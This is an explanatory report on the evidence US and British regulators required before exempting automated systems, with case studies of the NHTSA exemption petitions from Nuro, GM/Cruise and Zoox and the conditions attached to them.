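# What evidence regulators demanded before exempting novel automated systems

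## Exemptions, special approval routes and sandboxes

A regulatory exemption is permission to operate without meeting a rule that would otherwise apply. Over the past decade, developers of automated systems have sought special permission for driverless vehicles with no steering wheel, software that diagnoses disease without a specialist, and lending models that replace much of a credit officer's judgment. These permissions fall into four types, although people often call all of them exemptions or sandboxes.

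The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, can lift a vehicle rule for a particular manufacturer. Of the routes described here, only this one is plainly an exemption in law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can create a new class of medical device with its own requirements, or review a promising device faster while holding it to the usual standard. Both are ways of satisfying the law. Financial regulators in the United States and Britain have promised in letters not to act against a product, which leaves the rule in place. They have also supervised small trials of products with real customers, which may or may not include a waived rule.

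The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, explains in its 2017 recommendation *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* that agencies grant exemptions because general rules sometimes fit a situation badly. Enforcing a rule makes the least sense when the applicant can demonstrate another way to achieve the rule's purpose. But an agency needs legal authority to grant an exemption, and exempting one firm while holding its rivals to the rule can be favoritism or look like it. ACUS also advised agencies that keep granting similar exemptions to consider rewriting the rule.

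### Rules that assume a person

Vehicles give the clearest examples. Manufacturers must certify that each vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the US rules on vehicle equipment and performance. NHTSA wrote many of these rules decades ago with a human driver in mind. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes several standards that make little sense for a vehicle without manual controls. Separate standards require windshield wipers and washers, defrosting, a display of the gear position, and a placard on the "driver's side", which a vehicle with no driver's seat does not have. The agency proposed changes to all of these in March and April 2026. In June it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

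Until such changes take effect, the default rule applies to any developer without an exemption. For vehicles, that rule is strict. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment* bars anyone from making a noncomplying vehicle for sale, or selling one, unless an exception applies. A delivery van that carries no people and has no windshield wipers is therefore illegal to sell without an exception, even if it never crashes.

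A car that keeps its steering wheel, pedals and wipers can also meet every standard while an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do all of the driving at least in defined conditions, drives it around a city. Its maker needs no exemption, because no FMVSS yet measures how well an ADS drives. NHTSA announced only in March 2026 that it was starting work on such a standard. Whether a driverless vehicle needs an exemption therefore depends on its equipment and is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The agency can still investigate crashes and seek recalls when no exemption is needed.

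Medical rules often assume a human by limiting who may act. US states reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, so software that prescribes on its own needs special permission, however accurate it is. In lending, no general rule requires a human loan officer, but US credit law forbids discrimination and requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. A loan officer with a short list of criteria can easily give those reasons, but a lender whose model uses hundreds of variables may not know whether a regulator will accept its explanations. That uncertainty can keep a product off the market.

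### Exemptions from vehicle standards

The main route for vehicles is section 30113 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, which allows the Secretary of Transportation, acting through NHTSA, to exempt vehicles temporarily from a safety standard. NHTSA calls this a general exemption, and people in the industry call it a Part 555 exemption, after the regulation that implements it. The agency must find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the aims of the vehicle safety law, and that the application meets at least one of four bases. These bases differ considerably in what the agency compares the new vehicle against.

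| Basis | What the manufacturer must establish | Safety comparator | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause substantial hardship despite a good-faith effort | None in the basis itself | Three years; only for makers of 10,000 vehicles a year or fewer |
| New safety feature | The exemption would ease the feature's development or field evaluation | The standard itself: the feature must be at least as safe | Two years; 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months |
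| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would ease the vehicle's development or field evaluation | The same vehicle's safety, which must not fall "unreasonably" | Two years; 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months |
| Equal overall safety | Compliance would prevent the sale of the vehicle | Nonexempt vehicles: overall safety must be at least equal | Two years; 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months |

The low-emission basis allows some loss of safety, while the equal-safety basis allows a vehicle to fall short of one standard if it makes up for it elsewhere. According to NHTSA, applicants with ADS vehicles have typically relied on at least one of the last three bases.

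An applicant must submit a showing, which is the evidence and argument that a regulator requires before it gives permission. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* separates required information from information that is only helpful. For the equal-safety basis, a manufacturer must describe how the vehicle differs from a compliant one, list safety features beyond those the standards require, and supply the results of any tests, including tests in which the vehicle fails the standard. These items mostly concern the vehicle itself. Information about how the software drives is in a separate list that the agency only "suggests". It includes the conditions in which the system can operate, the miles it has driven, any incidents that caused death or injury, the results of outside assessments, and the safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that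 a system is acceptably safe. NHTSA wants this material chiefly to judge the public interest and to set operating conditions, though an applicant may also use it to argue equal safety.

The statute leaves a lot to the agency's judgment because it does not specify whether "overall safety level" means how well the vehicle's body protects people in a crash, how rarely the vehicle crashes, or both.

After receiving an application, NHTSA publishes a notice, takes public comments, and then publishes its decision with reasons. It may make the exemption conditional, so that it lasts only while the holder meets stated terms. Until recently NHTSA attached terms infrequently, and when it did, it fixed one set for the whole life of the vehicles. In June 2025 the agency announced a more flexible method for ADS vehicles. The exemption can now contain a permanent condition that subjects the vehicles to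 continuing oversight, while a separate operational authorization sets where and how they may run. A company might start with a low-speed service in one district and later ask NHTSA to widen it, without applying for a new exemption.

A manufacturer may build exempted vehicles for up to two years. Vehicles built in that time can stay on the road afterward, but remain subject to the exemption's terms for the rest of their life. The statute applies the annual cap of 2,500 to vehicles "sold", but NHTSA also counts vehicles that a company leases or runs commercially. A robotaxi operator that never sells a car can therefore add at most 5,000 vehicles over a full two-year exemption. It can apply for renewal under the same tests. NHTSA can end or change an exemption that no longer serves the public interest, or one that it granted on false or misleading information, and any interested person may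 petition it to do so.

Section 30114(a) provides a narrower exemption for vehicles that are not yet in commercial service. It lets NHTSA exempt vehicles for research, investigations, demonstrations, training, racing, show or display. The section does not require a comparison with the safety of other vehicles or cap the number exempted, but it lets the agency set necessary terms. From 2016 through 2025, NHTSA issued these exemptions for more than 460 imported ADS vehicles in 31 states. Vehicles built in the United States became eligible in April 2025.

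Congress is considering a different test for trucks and buses. Under the BUILD America 250 Act, which a House committee advanced by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026, the Department of Transportation would write a standard requiring a safety case that an automated commercial vehicle performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. The comparison would clearly include how the vehicle drives. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reported in June that a second House committee had not reached bipartisan consensus on the SELF DRIVE Act, the leading bill on automated vehicles more broadly.

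### A new class of medical device

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices need only general controls, the baseline requirements for all devices. Class II devices also need special controls, which the FDA writes for one type of device. Class III devices ordinarily need premarket approval, the most demanding review. Many ordinary devices avoid that review because their makers can show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, known as a predicate. Makers of novel devices can't do this because no predicate exists.

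A new device with no predicate falls into class III automatically, even if its risks are modest. Congress created an alternative, de novo classification, in 1997. According to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries*, a developer at first had to try the equivalence route and fail before requesting de novo classification. Since 2012, developers have been able to request it directly.

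To grant a De Novo request, the FDA must find that general controls, alone or with special controls, provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, and that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. The FDA's 2021 rule, *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process*, puts a device in class II only if there is enough information to write special controls that give this assurance. The developer proposes a class, explains which controls would suffice and why, and supplies laboratory results and, where relevant, clinical data. If the FDA declines the request, the device stays in class III and the developer cannot legally market it. The developer can then gather more evidence and ask again, or apply for premarket approval, according to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*.

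A successful developer has met the FDA's approval standard rather than been exempted from it. The FDA writes new requirements for the device, which also bind later devices of the same type. Makers of those later devices can use the first one as a predicate. An NHTSA exemption, by contrast, covers one manufacturer's vehicles and expires.

"Reasonable assurance" has no numerical definition, and the comparator varies by device. For a diagnostic device, the argument usually depends on sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a disease that 100 of them have. If 90 of those 100 test positive and 810 of the 900 healthy people test negative, sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent. The other 90 healthy people also test positive, so half of the 180 positive results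 are wrong.

A regulator has to look at both sensitivity and specificity, because a device that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity and no specificity. It also has to choose what counts as good enough. The test in the example would pass if the FDA set a fixed target of 85 percent on each measure, but the same results would fail if the FDA required the device to match specialists who score 95 percent on each.

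### Faster review under the same standard

The FDA grants breakthrough designation to devices that promise more effective treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. Developers get closer contact with FDA staff and priority review of their submissions. The FDA describes the aim as faster development and review "while preserving the statutory standards" for authorization. A designated device must still be authorized through one of the ordinary routes. IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, and DermaSensor, which helps doctors assess skin lesions for cancer, both had the designation and entered the market by de novo classification.

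The FDA grants Breakthrough designation well before a device is proven, so a company announcing a designation has not yet shown the agency that its device works. By the end of 2025 the FDA had granted 1,246 designations and counted 185 marketing authorizations for designated devices, according to its *Breakthrough Devices Program*. Some of the other devices are still in development, so the difference between the two figures is not a failure rate.

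### Letters and supervised trials

Regulators can also leave a requirement in place and decide not to enforce it, which lawyers call enforcement discretion. In a no-action letter, agency staff say in advance that they do not intend to act against a described product on specified grounds. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has offered these letters alongside approvals under its Compliance Assistance Sandbox, which give firmer protection. Mayer Brown's *New Action on No-Action Letters* (2025) explains that a no-action letter brings relief from CFPB supervision and enforcement, whereas a sandbox approval lets a company rely on a statutory safe harbor from liability.

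A promise from an agency is weak because the agency can withdraw it. The CFPB set up both programs in 2019 and rescinded them in 2022 after concluding that they had not led to innovation that benefited consumers or the wider market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. The CFPB brought both back in January 2025.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited trial of a product with real customers under adjusted rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs one in which tests are typically small and short, with few consumers. Firms in the same sandbox can have different legal positions. The FCA may waive or modify one of its own rules for a test, which is a full exemption, but it cannot waive national or international law. Where neither a waiver nor individual guidance is possible, it can issue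 a "no enforcement action" letter. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* warns that such a letter covers only the FCA's own disciplinary action during the test and does not limit the firm's liability to consumers.

In all of these arrangements, the developer produces most of the evidence itself. Outside assessment is optional under NHTSA's guidance, and the FDA relies largely on studies that applicants submit. Even strong results are less convincing if nobody independent has examined them, and the conditions of an approval do less good without checks that the holder is meeting them. For each case, it therefore matters what the developer showed and against what comparator, who checked it, what conditions the regulator attached, and what happened once the system was in use.

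## Nuro's delivery vehicle and General Motors' undecided petitions

In October 2018 Nuro, a California start-up, asked NHTSA to exempt a small electric delivery vehicle with no seats. The agency agreed in February 2020, granting the first general exemption for a vehicle with an ADS. General Motors (GM) asked twice, in January 2018 and February 2022, for permission to carry passengers in cars without steering wheels, but withdrew both petitions before NHTSA decided either one. Both companies applied under the same statute and process, but NHTSA could decide Nuro's request without judging how well the software drove, which would have been much harder with GM's petitions.

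### A vehicle that already had a legal twin

Nuro's president and co-founder, Dave Ferguson, requested the exemption in a 20-page letter, *Petition for Exemption from Certain Provisions of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard* (2018). The vehicle, called the R2X and later the R2, weighed about 2,500 pounds unladen and could not exceed 25 miles per hour. It had two cargo compartments and drove using 12 cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Remote operators monitored it and could take control.

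The R2X was a low-speed vehicle, a class that NHTSA created in 1998 for golf-cart-sized electric cars. Ordinary cars must meet many safety standards, but a low-speed vehicle had to meet only one when Nuro applied. That standard requires lights, reflectors, mirrors, a windshield, a parking brake, a backup camera, and a seat belt at each seat, but not a steering wheel or pedals. In *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020), NHTSA pointed out that the two most unusual things about the R2X, its lack of occupants and its automated driving, therefore needed no exemption.

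Nuro showed this within two months of applying. In December 2018 it began delivering groceries for a Kroger store in Scottsdale, Arizona, with the R1, a very similar vehicle that also had no occupants and ran on an ADS. The R1 had mirrors and a proper windshield, and Nuro certified that it met the standard. In its petition, Nuro was asking NHTSA for permission to leave some parts off.

### The missing equipment

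NHTSA published the petition in March 2019 with 39 questions for the public and received 24 comments. It then considered Nuro's requests one at a time.

The standard requires mirrors so that a human driver can see what is behind the vehicle. Nuro answered that the R2X's sensors covered all 360 degrees around it and continuously sent data to the software. Ferguson described the cameras' weatherproofing and explained how the vehicle would pull over if one failed, but offered no comparative test, because the standard sets no performance level for mirrors. Nuro added that a protruding mirror could hit a pedestrian. No one who commented on the mirrors defended the mirrors themselves, but the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, wanted Nuro to show that the software would react to a potential crash as a human using mirrors would. NHTSA replied that the group had cited no legal basis for such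 a test. The agency concluded that mirrors did nothing useful on this vehicle and that removing them might make it slightly safer for people outside.

Windshield glass lets a driver see out and helps keep occupants inside in a crash. The R2X carried no people, so it needed glass for neither purpose. Nuro also argued that glass would make the vehicle more dangerous to pedestrians, because heavy glass needs rigid supports. It proposed a softer front with a "crumple zone", and a panel that looked like a windshield to show other road users which way the vehicle was facing. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state licensing officials, and the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that Nuro had not shown that the crumple zone worked. NHTSA agreed and gave the crumple zone no weight, but it granted the request on the narrower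 ground that a windshield has no safety purpose in a vehicle with no occupants.

The rear-visibility rule limits how long the backup camera's image may stay on after the driver finishes reversing, because it could distract someone driving forward. Nuro argued that the image would not distract software, and that switching off a rear camera would remove part of the vehicle's view. NHTSA accepted this too. Nuro had also asked for an exemption from a "deactivation" requirement, but it had misread the rule, which restricts when a system may switch the image off but does not require it to do so. NHTSA dismissed that request as moot.

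The exemption also changed how the R2X's backup camera would be tested. NHTSA's procedure tells the tester to fill the fuel tank, position the driver's seat, adjust the steering wheel and open the driver's door, but the R2X had none of these. Nuro proposed instead to charge the battery, treat the remote operator's seat as the driver's seat, point the wheels forward and open the cargo doors. AAMVA said it was "skeptical" about the remote operator's seat. NHTSA found all four substitutes reasonable because the camera would still have to meet the same limits on field of view, image size and response time.

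Nuro's most ambitious piece of evidence was an estimate of how many fatal backing crashes the R2X would avoid. It borrowed a formula from NHTSA's own analysis of backup cameras, which multiplies three proportions:

- the share of cases in which the victim was somewhere the equipment could detect;
- the share in which the equipment works;
- the share in which the driver reacts and avoids the crash.

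NHTSA had estimated 90, 100 and 37 percent for a camera with a 180-degree view, so such a camera would prevent about a third of these crashes. Nuro put its own three figures at 100 percent. To support the third figure, it randomly selected 12 scenes with a pedestrian nearby from two months of its vehicles' driving, then simulated how its current software would have responded. The software detected the person or object and avoided a crash in all 12.

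Twelve successes in a row are weak evidence for a claim of perfection, because software that failed in one such scene out of five would still pass all 12 about 7 percent of the time. Nuro noted that most of the studies behind NHTSA's figures used similarly small samples. That is a reasonable defense of a rough estimate like 37 percent, but it does little to support a claim of 100 percent. Nuro also ran the simulations itself, and the driving history included forward motion as well as reversing.

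NHTSA did not rely on any of this. When Advocates urged it to check whether the R2X would brake for an object behind it, the agency replied that the rule covers only the information a driver receives, not what the driver does with it. Writing performance requirements for automatic braking would take significant research, which the agency did not consider feasible for an exemption covering so few vehicles.

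### What NHTSA decided about the driving software

The outcome depended largely on what NHTSA compared the R2X with. The agency compared an R2X without the equipment to one that had it. Both would run the same ADS, so any weakness in the software would not affect the comparison. NHTSA wrote that the law did not require it to judge the vehicle's "absolute level of safety", so it made no finding on how well the R2X drove.

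Several groups thought this missed the main danger. AAMVA, Advocates and the National Society of Professional Engineers complained that Nuro had supplied too little information about the software. The Center for Auto Safety, which gave the fullest argument, said that many vehicle standards have "an implicit human operator bias", so a company that removes equipment meant for a driver should have to show that its system reproduces the human senses and judgment the standard relied on. Securing America's Future Energy, an energy-policy group, replied that the statute requires a comparison with a compliant vehicle, which in this case would also be driverless. NHTSA agreed with Securing America's Future Energy.

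This reading of the statute is hard to fault. Nuro could already run its software legally in the R1, so refusing the exemption would have put mirrors and glass back on the vehicle without changing how it drove. But under this reasoning, a company with mediocre software could pass the safety test as easily as one with excellent software, unless NHTSA had grounds to call the software defective. On whether Nuro's software was defective, the agency said only that, given the company's record of road testing, it had no basis to believe the ADS posed an unreasonable risk.

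In its public-interest finding, NHTSA gave weight to benefits that automated driving might eventually bring, such as fewer crashes, lower emissions and better delivery services for poor communities, though it admitted that it could not predict their extent. But it left the risks of automated driving out of its safety finding. It addressed those risks by reasoning that a light, slow, unoccupied vehicle was a low-risk way to try the technology, and by setting conditions on how Nuro ran it.

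The agency also limited the precedent by saying that it might still examine an ADS's competence if a manufacturer needed relief from many more requirements than Nuro did.

### Conditions for the life of the vehicles

The exemption required Nuro to:

- report any crash within 24 hours, then within seven days supply data on speed and braking;
- provide a timeline of the 30 seconds before a crash, including the sensor readings, how the software classified nearby objects and what commands it gave;
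- report every 90 days on miles traveled, software changes, traffic violations, abrupt movements and encounters with police;
- describe in the same reports every time the vehicle resorted to an emergency pullover or a remote operator took over, even if nothing went wrong;
- meet with NHTSA staff every quarter;
- stop every vehicle after a cybersecurity incident that might affect safety, and get NHTSA's approval before restarting;
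- have a way to halt the whole fleet if NHTSA or Nuro found an unreasonable risk;
- obey state and local laws, and keep ownership and control of the vehicles;
- run a hotline or similar channel for safety concerns.

Nuro had suggested reporting only a small subset of crashes, or only matters related to the missing equipment. That would have left out the software entirely. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade group, wanted any reporting to end with the two-year exemption, and argued that NHTSA could learn about the software from the safety self-assessments that companies publish. NHTSA answered that it cannot compel anyone to submit those assessments, and it imposed the broader reporting for the vehicles' whole useful life.

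These terms were demanding for a slow delivery cart, but they set no maximum rate of crashes or remote takeovers and did not require an outside body to check Nuro's reports. In its public announcement, NHTSA also described "required outreach" to the places where the vehicles would run, but the actual condition was weaker. Nuro had to coordinate its deployments with state and local authorities as their own laws required.

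### What became of the R2

The exemption let Nuro build up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. The company planned to start with far fewer, and to have safety drivers supervise the early road tests. The public copy of its petition leaves blank the number of vehicles it intended to use through 2019. At the time of the grant, KQED reported that Nuro planned to use the R2 for a Walmart grocery service in Houston.

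The exemption expired in February 2022. Nuro then laid off hundreds of people in two rounds, and in September 2024 it switched from delivery robots to licensing its driving software to carmakers and transport companies (Hope, 2024, *Self-Driving Tech Startup to License System to Automakers*). In July 2025 it announced a robotaxi program with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. Nuro's business troubles seem to have affected the R2 more than anything NHTSA required.

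### Two petitions for cars that carry people

GM's first petition reached NHTSA nine months before Nuro's. It covered an electric car based on the Chevrolet Bolt, with no steering wheel, pedals or manual gear selector. GM planned to make up to 2,500 a year for its own ride service and needed relief from parts of 16 standards, including those on brakes and stability control. GM called "exemption" a misnomer because it meant to satisfy the purpose of every rule through a different design.

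NHTSA opened the GM and Nuro petitions for comment on the same day in March 2019. In its notice *General Motors, LLC*, the agency called the GM petition "an important case of first impression". For the first time, it would have to compare a car in which software made all the driving decisions with the ordinary Bolt, in which a human made almost all of them. The quality of GM's software would therefore affect the comparison, whereas the quality of Nuro's canceled out. NHTSA warned that this difference in who made the decisions could affect how much safety people got from the equipment that the standards require. For example, a brake system prevents few crashes if the driver, human or software, applies it too late.

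The agency never answered that question. GM withdrew the Bolt petition in 2020 after Cruise, its majority-owned self-driving company, decided to seek approval for a different vehicle. Just Auto noted at the time that NHTSA had spent 15 months on the petition before asking for public comment.

The new vehicle was the Cruise Origin, a box-shaped electric shuttle with sliding doors and six seats in two facing rows. GM filed a petition for it in February 2022, seeking relief from parts of nine standards, but by July NHTSA listed only six. GM had expected a pending rule on occupant protection to change the other three.

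Much of GM's argument followed Nuro's. The Origin needed no gear display because the software received the gear position electronically. A sensor-cleaning system would replace windshield wipers. The software would also cancel the turn signals, since there was no steering wheel to do it. But the Origin would carry people, so GM also needed evidence about crashes. It ran thousands of computer simulations covering dozens of frontal, side and rear crash scenarios, and backed these with physical tests using dummies of different sizes. The vehicle would not normally start a ride until everyone had buckled up.

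GM's main evidence on driving was that the software had covered more than three million miles on public roads with no incidents involving serious injury or death. People die on American roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so an average human driver would very probably cover three million miles without killing anyone. Trained operators had also sat behind the wheel during much of the testing, ready to take over. Cruise's co-founder recorded a first driverless pickup only in November 2021, three months before the petition. GM added 1.2 million hours of simulated driving, which could cover rare and dangerous situations, but its value depended on how well the company had modeled them.

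GM cited the Nuro decision as a precedent, and by 2022 its situation was similar to Nuro's. Cruise was already operating Bolt-based cars that kept their steering wheels and met every vehicle standard, and the Origin would use the same core software. NHTSA could have left the software out of its review again because it was already on the road legally. But the Origin weighed about 6,800 pounds, would carry passengers and was eventually meant for highways. It also needed exemptions from many more requirements, and NHTSA had said that it might examine the software in such a case.

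The City and County of San Francisco (2023), which had firsthand experience of Cruise, also criticized the petition. It submitted evidence of what it called "street interference incidents" involving driverless cars. It said it knew of no state or federal agency collecting data on the new hazards of driverless operation, and asked NHTSA to make such data collection a condition of any approval for the Origin.

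### The crash in October 2023

In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian, causing serious injuries, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Closes Safety Investigation of Cruise Robotaxis*. NHTSA opened an investigation that month into whether Cruise's vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians. In November Cruise recalled its driving software.

Because Cruise's cars had the usual controls and needed no exemption, NHTSA could act only after problems appeared. It was already doing so in a separate investigation, opened in 2022, of Cruise cars that braked sharply or stopped in the street. In its closing summary, NHTSA counted 7,632 hard-braking events based on how abruptly the car slowed, whether or not the braking was appropriate. It found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.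 None of the stopped-car incidents it reviewed had led to a crash or injury, though it thought the risk depended heavily on where a car stopped. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles in August 2024 while disputing that a recall was necessary.

In July 2024 GM put the Origin on indefinite hold and turned to a next-generation Bolt. Carrier Management (2024) reported that NHTSA still had not acted on the petition, and GM withdrew it that October. In December the company stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, expecting to save more than $1 billion a year (Panday, 2024, *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*). The company also had to pay a $500,000 criminal fine to resolve a Justice Department investigation (Shepardson, *US Agency Streamlining Self-Driving Car Exemption Reviews*). NHTSA closed its pedestrian investigation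 in January 2025, by which time Cruise's software was no longer running on public roads.

### The price of waiting

Nuro waited about 16 months for a decision on its petition. GM withdrew its petition for the Origin after 32 months without a decision. Ford filed a petition in July 2021 and withdrew it in 2023, after deciding to close its self-driving venture, Argo AI.

GM attributed its exit from robotaxis to the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. The crash had also damaged the business. A faster decision by NHTSA would not have removed either problem, though the delay did keep GM from putting the Origin into service after years of development. Cruise could still carry passengers in its Bolt-based cars the whole time.

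Citing a report by the RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, GM had argued more broadly in 2018 that every day without automated vehicles led to more deaths. That is true only if the vehicles are safer than human drivers, which GM had yet to show. A fleet growing by at most 2,500 vehicles a year would also have had little direct effect on national road deaths. The stronger reason to decide quickly was that a small, supervised fleet could have produced evidence about whether the vehicles were safer.

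Because NHTSA did not decide GM's petitions, it lost the data GM had offered to share on the Origin, along with the regular reports of remote takeovers, traffic violations and emergency stops that conditions like Nuro's would have brought. Cruise's existing fleet did not have to meet such conditions. A general NHTSA order required it to report crashes, which captures much less. The agency also never settled how to compare software with a human driver, so the next company to seek an exemption for a passenger vehicle had no ruling to build on.

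If NHTSA had approved the Origin in 2022, Cruise could have been running more vehicles on the same core software when it had to recall that software in 2023. The delay avoided that risk by luck. NHTSA had neither refused the petition nor explained any doubts about the driving, so it can't be credited with foreseeing the problem.

### Taking a company's word

Both companies supplied nearly all of the evidence for their own petitions. In Nuro's case this mattered less than one might expect, because anyone can check that its vehicle has no seats, and no further data is needed to conclude that a windshield would not protect anyone inside. NHTSA declined to rely on arguments that required trusting Nuro, such as the one about the crumple zone.

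If NHTSA had chosen to examine the driving, GM could not have won an exemption on the design alone. It would have needed mileage, incident counts and simulations, nearly all of which Cruise produced and controlled. GM's figure of three million miles without a serious injury could mislead even if accurate, because it covered the software only up to early 2022. Twenty months later, a Cruise car seriously injured someone. The figure also excluded incidents such as robotaxis blocking streets, which a city government had to bring to NHTSA's attention.

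Nuro's conditions did not solve this problem. They gave NHTSA the right to demand more information after a crash, but Nuro had to report the crash and compile the data. Calls to the required safety hotline also went to Nuro.

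## Zoox's robotaxi

Nuro and GM asked NHTSA for permission before putting an unusual vehicle into service. Zoox, an Amazon-owned company in California, instead declared in 2022 that its robotaxi already met every federal standard, although it had no steering wheel, pedals, mirrors or windshield wipers. NHTSA did not accept this, and after nearly three years of questions and inspections, the two sides settled on an exemption for free demonstration rides. In July 2026 NHTSA granted a second exemption, which lets Zoox charge fares. It was the first such exemption for a passenger vehicle built without human controls.

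### Certifying first

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles. They don't need NHTSA's approval for new models or have to submit test results, though the agency may check the vehicles afterward. Zoox showed its robotaxi to the public in December 2020. The electric vehicle has two rows of seats facing each other, steers with all four wheels, and can drive in either direction. On June 30, 2022, after about 18 months of testing, Zoox attached a label certifying that the robotaxi met all applicable standards.

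In September NHTSA issued its *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, a list of questions that the company had to answer under oath or face penalties of up to $24,423 a day. Some of the questions show how poorly the rules fit the vehicle. The regulations define a driver as the occupant sitting "immediately behind the steering control system", and NHTSA asked whether the robotaxi had one. It also asked how Zoox had decided which end was the front. The agency quoted a tweet in which Zoox said that wipers keep a car's view clear in the rain, but "Zoox isn't a car so it doesn't have that issue". It set the tweet beside the standard, which requires wipers on "each vehicle".

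In its reply that November, Zoox (2022) explained that it had in fact classified the vehicle as a passenger car for certification. It had tested compliance with 20 standards exactly as NHTSA's published procedures describe, and with four more after minor adjustments to the procedures. For another three, it had devised its own way of applying the controls and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. Many of the laboratories it hired also do testing for NHTSA.

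That is respectable evidence for requirements a test can measure, but testing could not satisfy requirements for equipment the vehicle lacked, such as wipers. For these, Zoox made the legal argument that NHTSA should read each standard in light of its safety purpose, as it had done before with new technology. In 1999 the agency accepted a hybrid car whose engine restarted by itself, although a literal reading of the standard ruled that out. In 2016 it accepted that a car could apply its own brake under a rule that referred to the brake being "depressed".

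These precedents were weaker than Zoox suggested. In both, the car still performed the function in question, though in an unusual way, whereas Zoox had left out parts that the standards name. NHTSA had also issued those interpretations itself, in letters, while Zoox certified its vehicle based on its own interpretation. The agency released the reply with the answers on individual standards redacted, so outsiders could not examine the reasoning for each standard.

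### The investigation and the way out of it

In March 2023 NHTSA opened a formal inquiry into the certification, covering 64 vehicles. Its staff inspected two of them, and in December 2024 the agency sent Zoox a report listing several apparent violations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that by March 2025 the discussions concerned mirrors, wipers, a defroster and a brake pedal. Zoox said that such equipment made sense only for human drivers. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told the newspaper that the episode "proves Zoox is willing to bend the rules to make progress".

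Zoox relented and requested an exemption in June 2025, two months after vehicles built in the United States became eligible for demonstration exemptions. Zoox (2025) admitted no fault and maintained that it had certified its robotaxis in good faith and under a reasonable reading of the standards. It also said that it would keep running them while NHTSA considered the matter, and that it expected an exemption to resolve the inquiry completely.

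NHTSA granted the exemption on August 4, 60 days after the request, and closed the inquiry the same day. Zoox had to cover or remove every statement that the vehicles complied with federal standards. It had already taken some 2023 models off public roads, and the exemption covered the others. NHTSA's closing summary (2025) calls Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicles when it could have sought an exemption. The summary contains no final ruling on whether the certification was false and mentions no penalty.

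This let Zoox keep its fleet on the road and gave NHTSA detailed control over vehicles that had been running without any special conditions. GM had asked for permission first and waited 32 months for a decision on the Origin that never came. Zoox was already driving in San Francisco, Foster City and the Las Vegas area by the time it asked, having certified its vehicles first. NHTSA could have pressed for a recall or penalties, and its inquiry lasted 29 months. Even so, a company watching the two cases could reasonably conclude that asking first had been the worse strategy.

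### The demonstration exemption

A demonstration exemption requires no safety comparison, so the public's protection depended on the exemption's terms. The permission letter from NHTSA (2025) was valid for one year and contained 28 conditions, one of which the agency blacked out entirely before releasing the letter.

Several conditions limited the program to demonstration. Zoox could not sell the vehicles, transfer them to anyone else, or collect fares, either directly or through a subscription. The permission covered only the vehicles on an attached list, and adding another, even of the same model, required a new request.

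NHTSA also limited where and when the vehicles could run. The robotaxis, which can reach 75 miles per hour, had to stay on listed roads with speed limits of no more than 25 miles per hour in San Francisco, 40 in Foster City and 45 in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Zoox could not operate in heavy rain, snow, ice, heavy fog or heavy smoke, in winds above 25 miles per hour, or on flooded or debris-covered roads. It needed the agency's permission to change a route, an operating condition or the vehicle's capabilities, and had to allow 45 days for an answer. It could install newer software only if that version did at least as much as the approved one.

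Other terms covered some of a driver's tasks. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty and attentive at all times, ready to make any vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over. Remote staff could drive a vehicle only in limited cases, such as recovering one that was stuck. Zoox also had to have people available to travel to any vehicle and move it out of the way. The software or a remote assistant had to be able to sound a horn audible at 200 feet.

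Zoox had to provide seat belts for passengers and tell them before they boarded that the vehicle was exempt from some federal standards. Labels inside and outside the vehicle carried the same warning. Children under eight could not ride, and older children needed an adult with them.

The reporting terms went furthest beyond what ordinary vehicles face:

| Deadline | What Zoox had to report |
|---|---|
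| One business day | Crashes, other risky contact, and any injury to passengers or other road users |
| 72 hours | Crashes and injuries abroad involving a similar vehicle |
| Five business days | Traffic citations; unexpected lane departures; vehicles that staff had to recover from a traffic lane; vehicles stuck in a lane for more than two minutes that needed outside help |
| Monthly | System failures; unplanned shutdowns of the driving software; unplanned human help; attempts to reach a safe stop; connections lost for over 15 seconds; harsh braking or acceleration; miles driven by each vehicle |
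| Yearly | Whether each vehicle was still in use |

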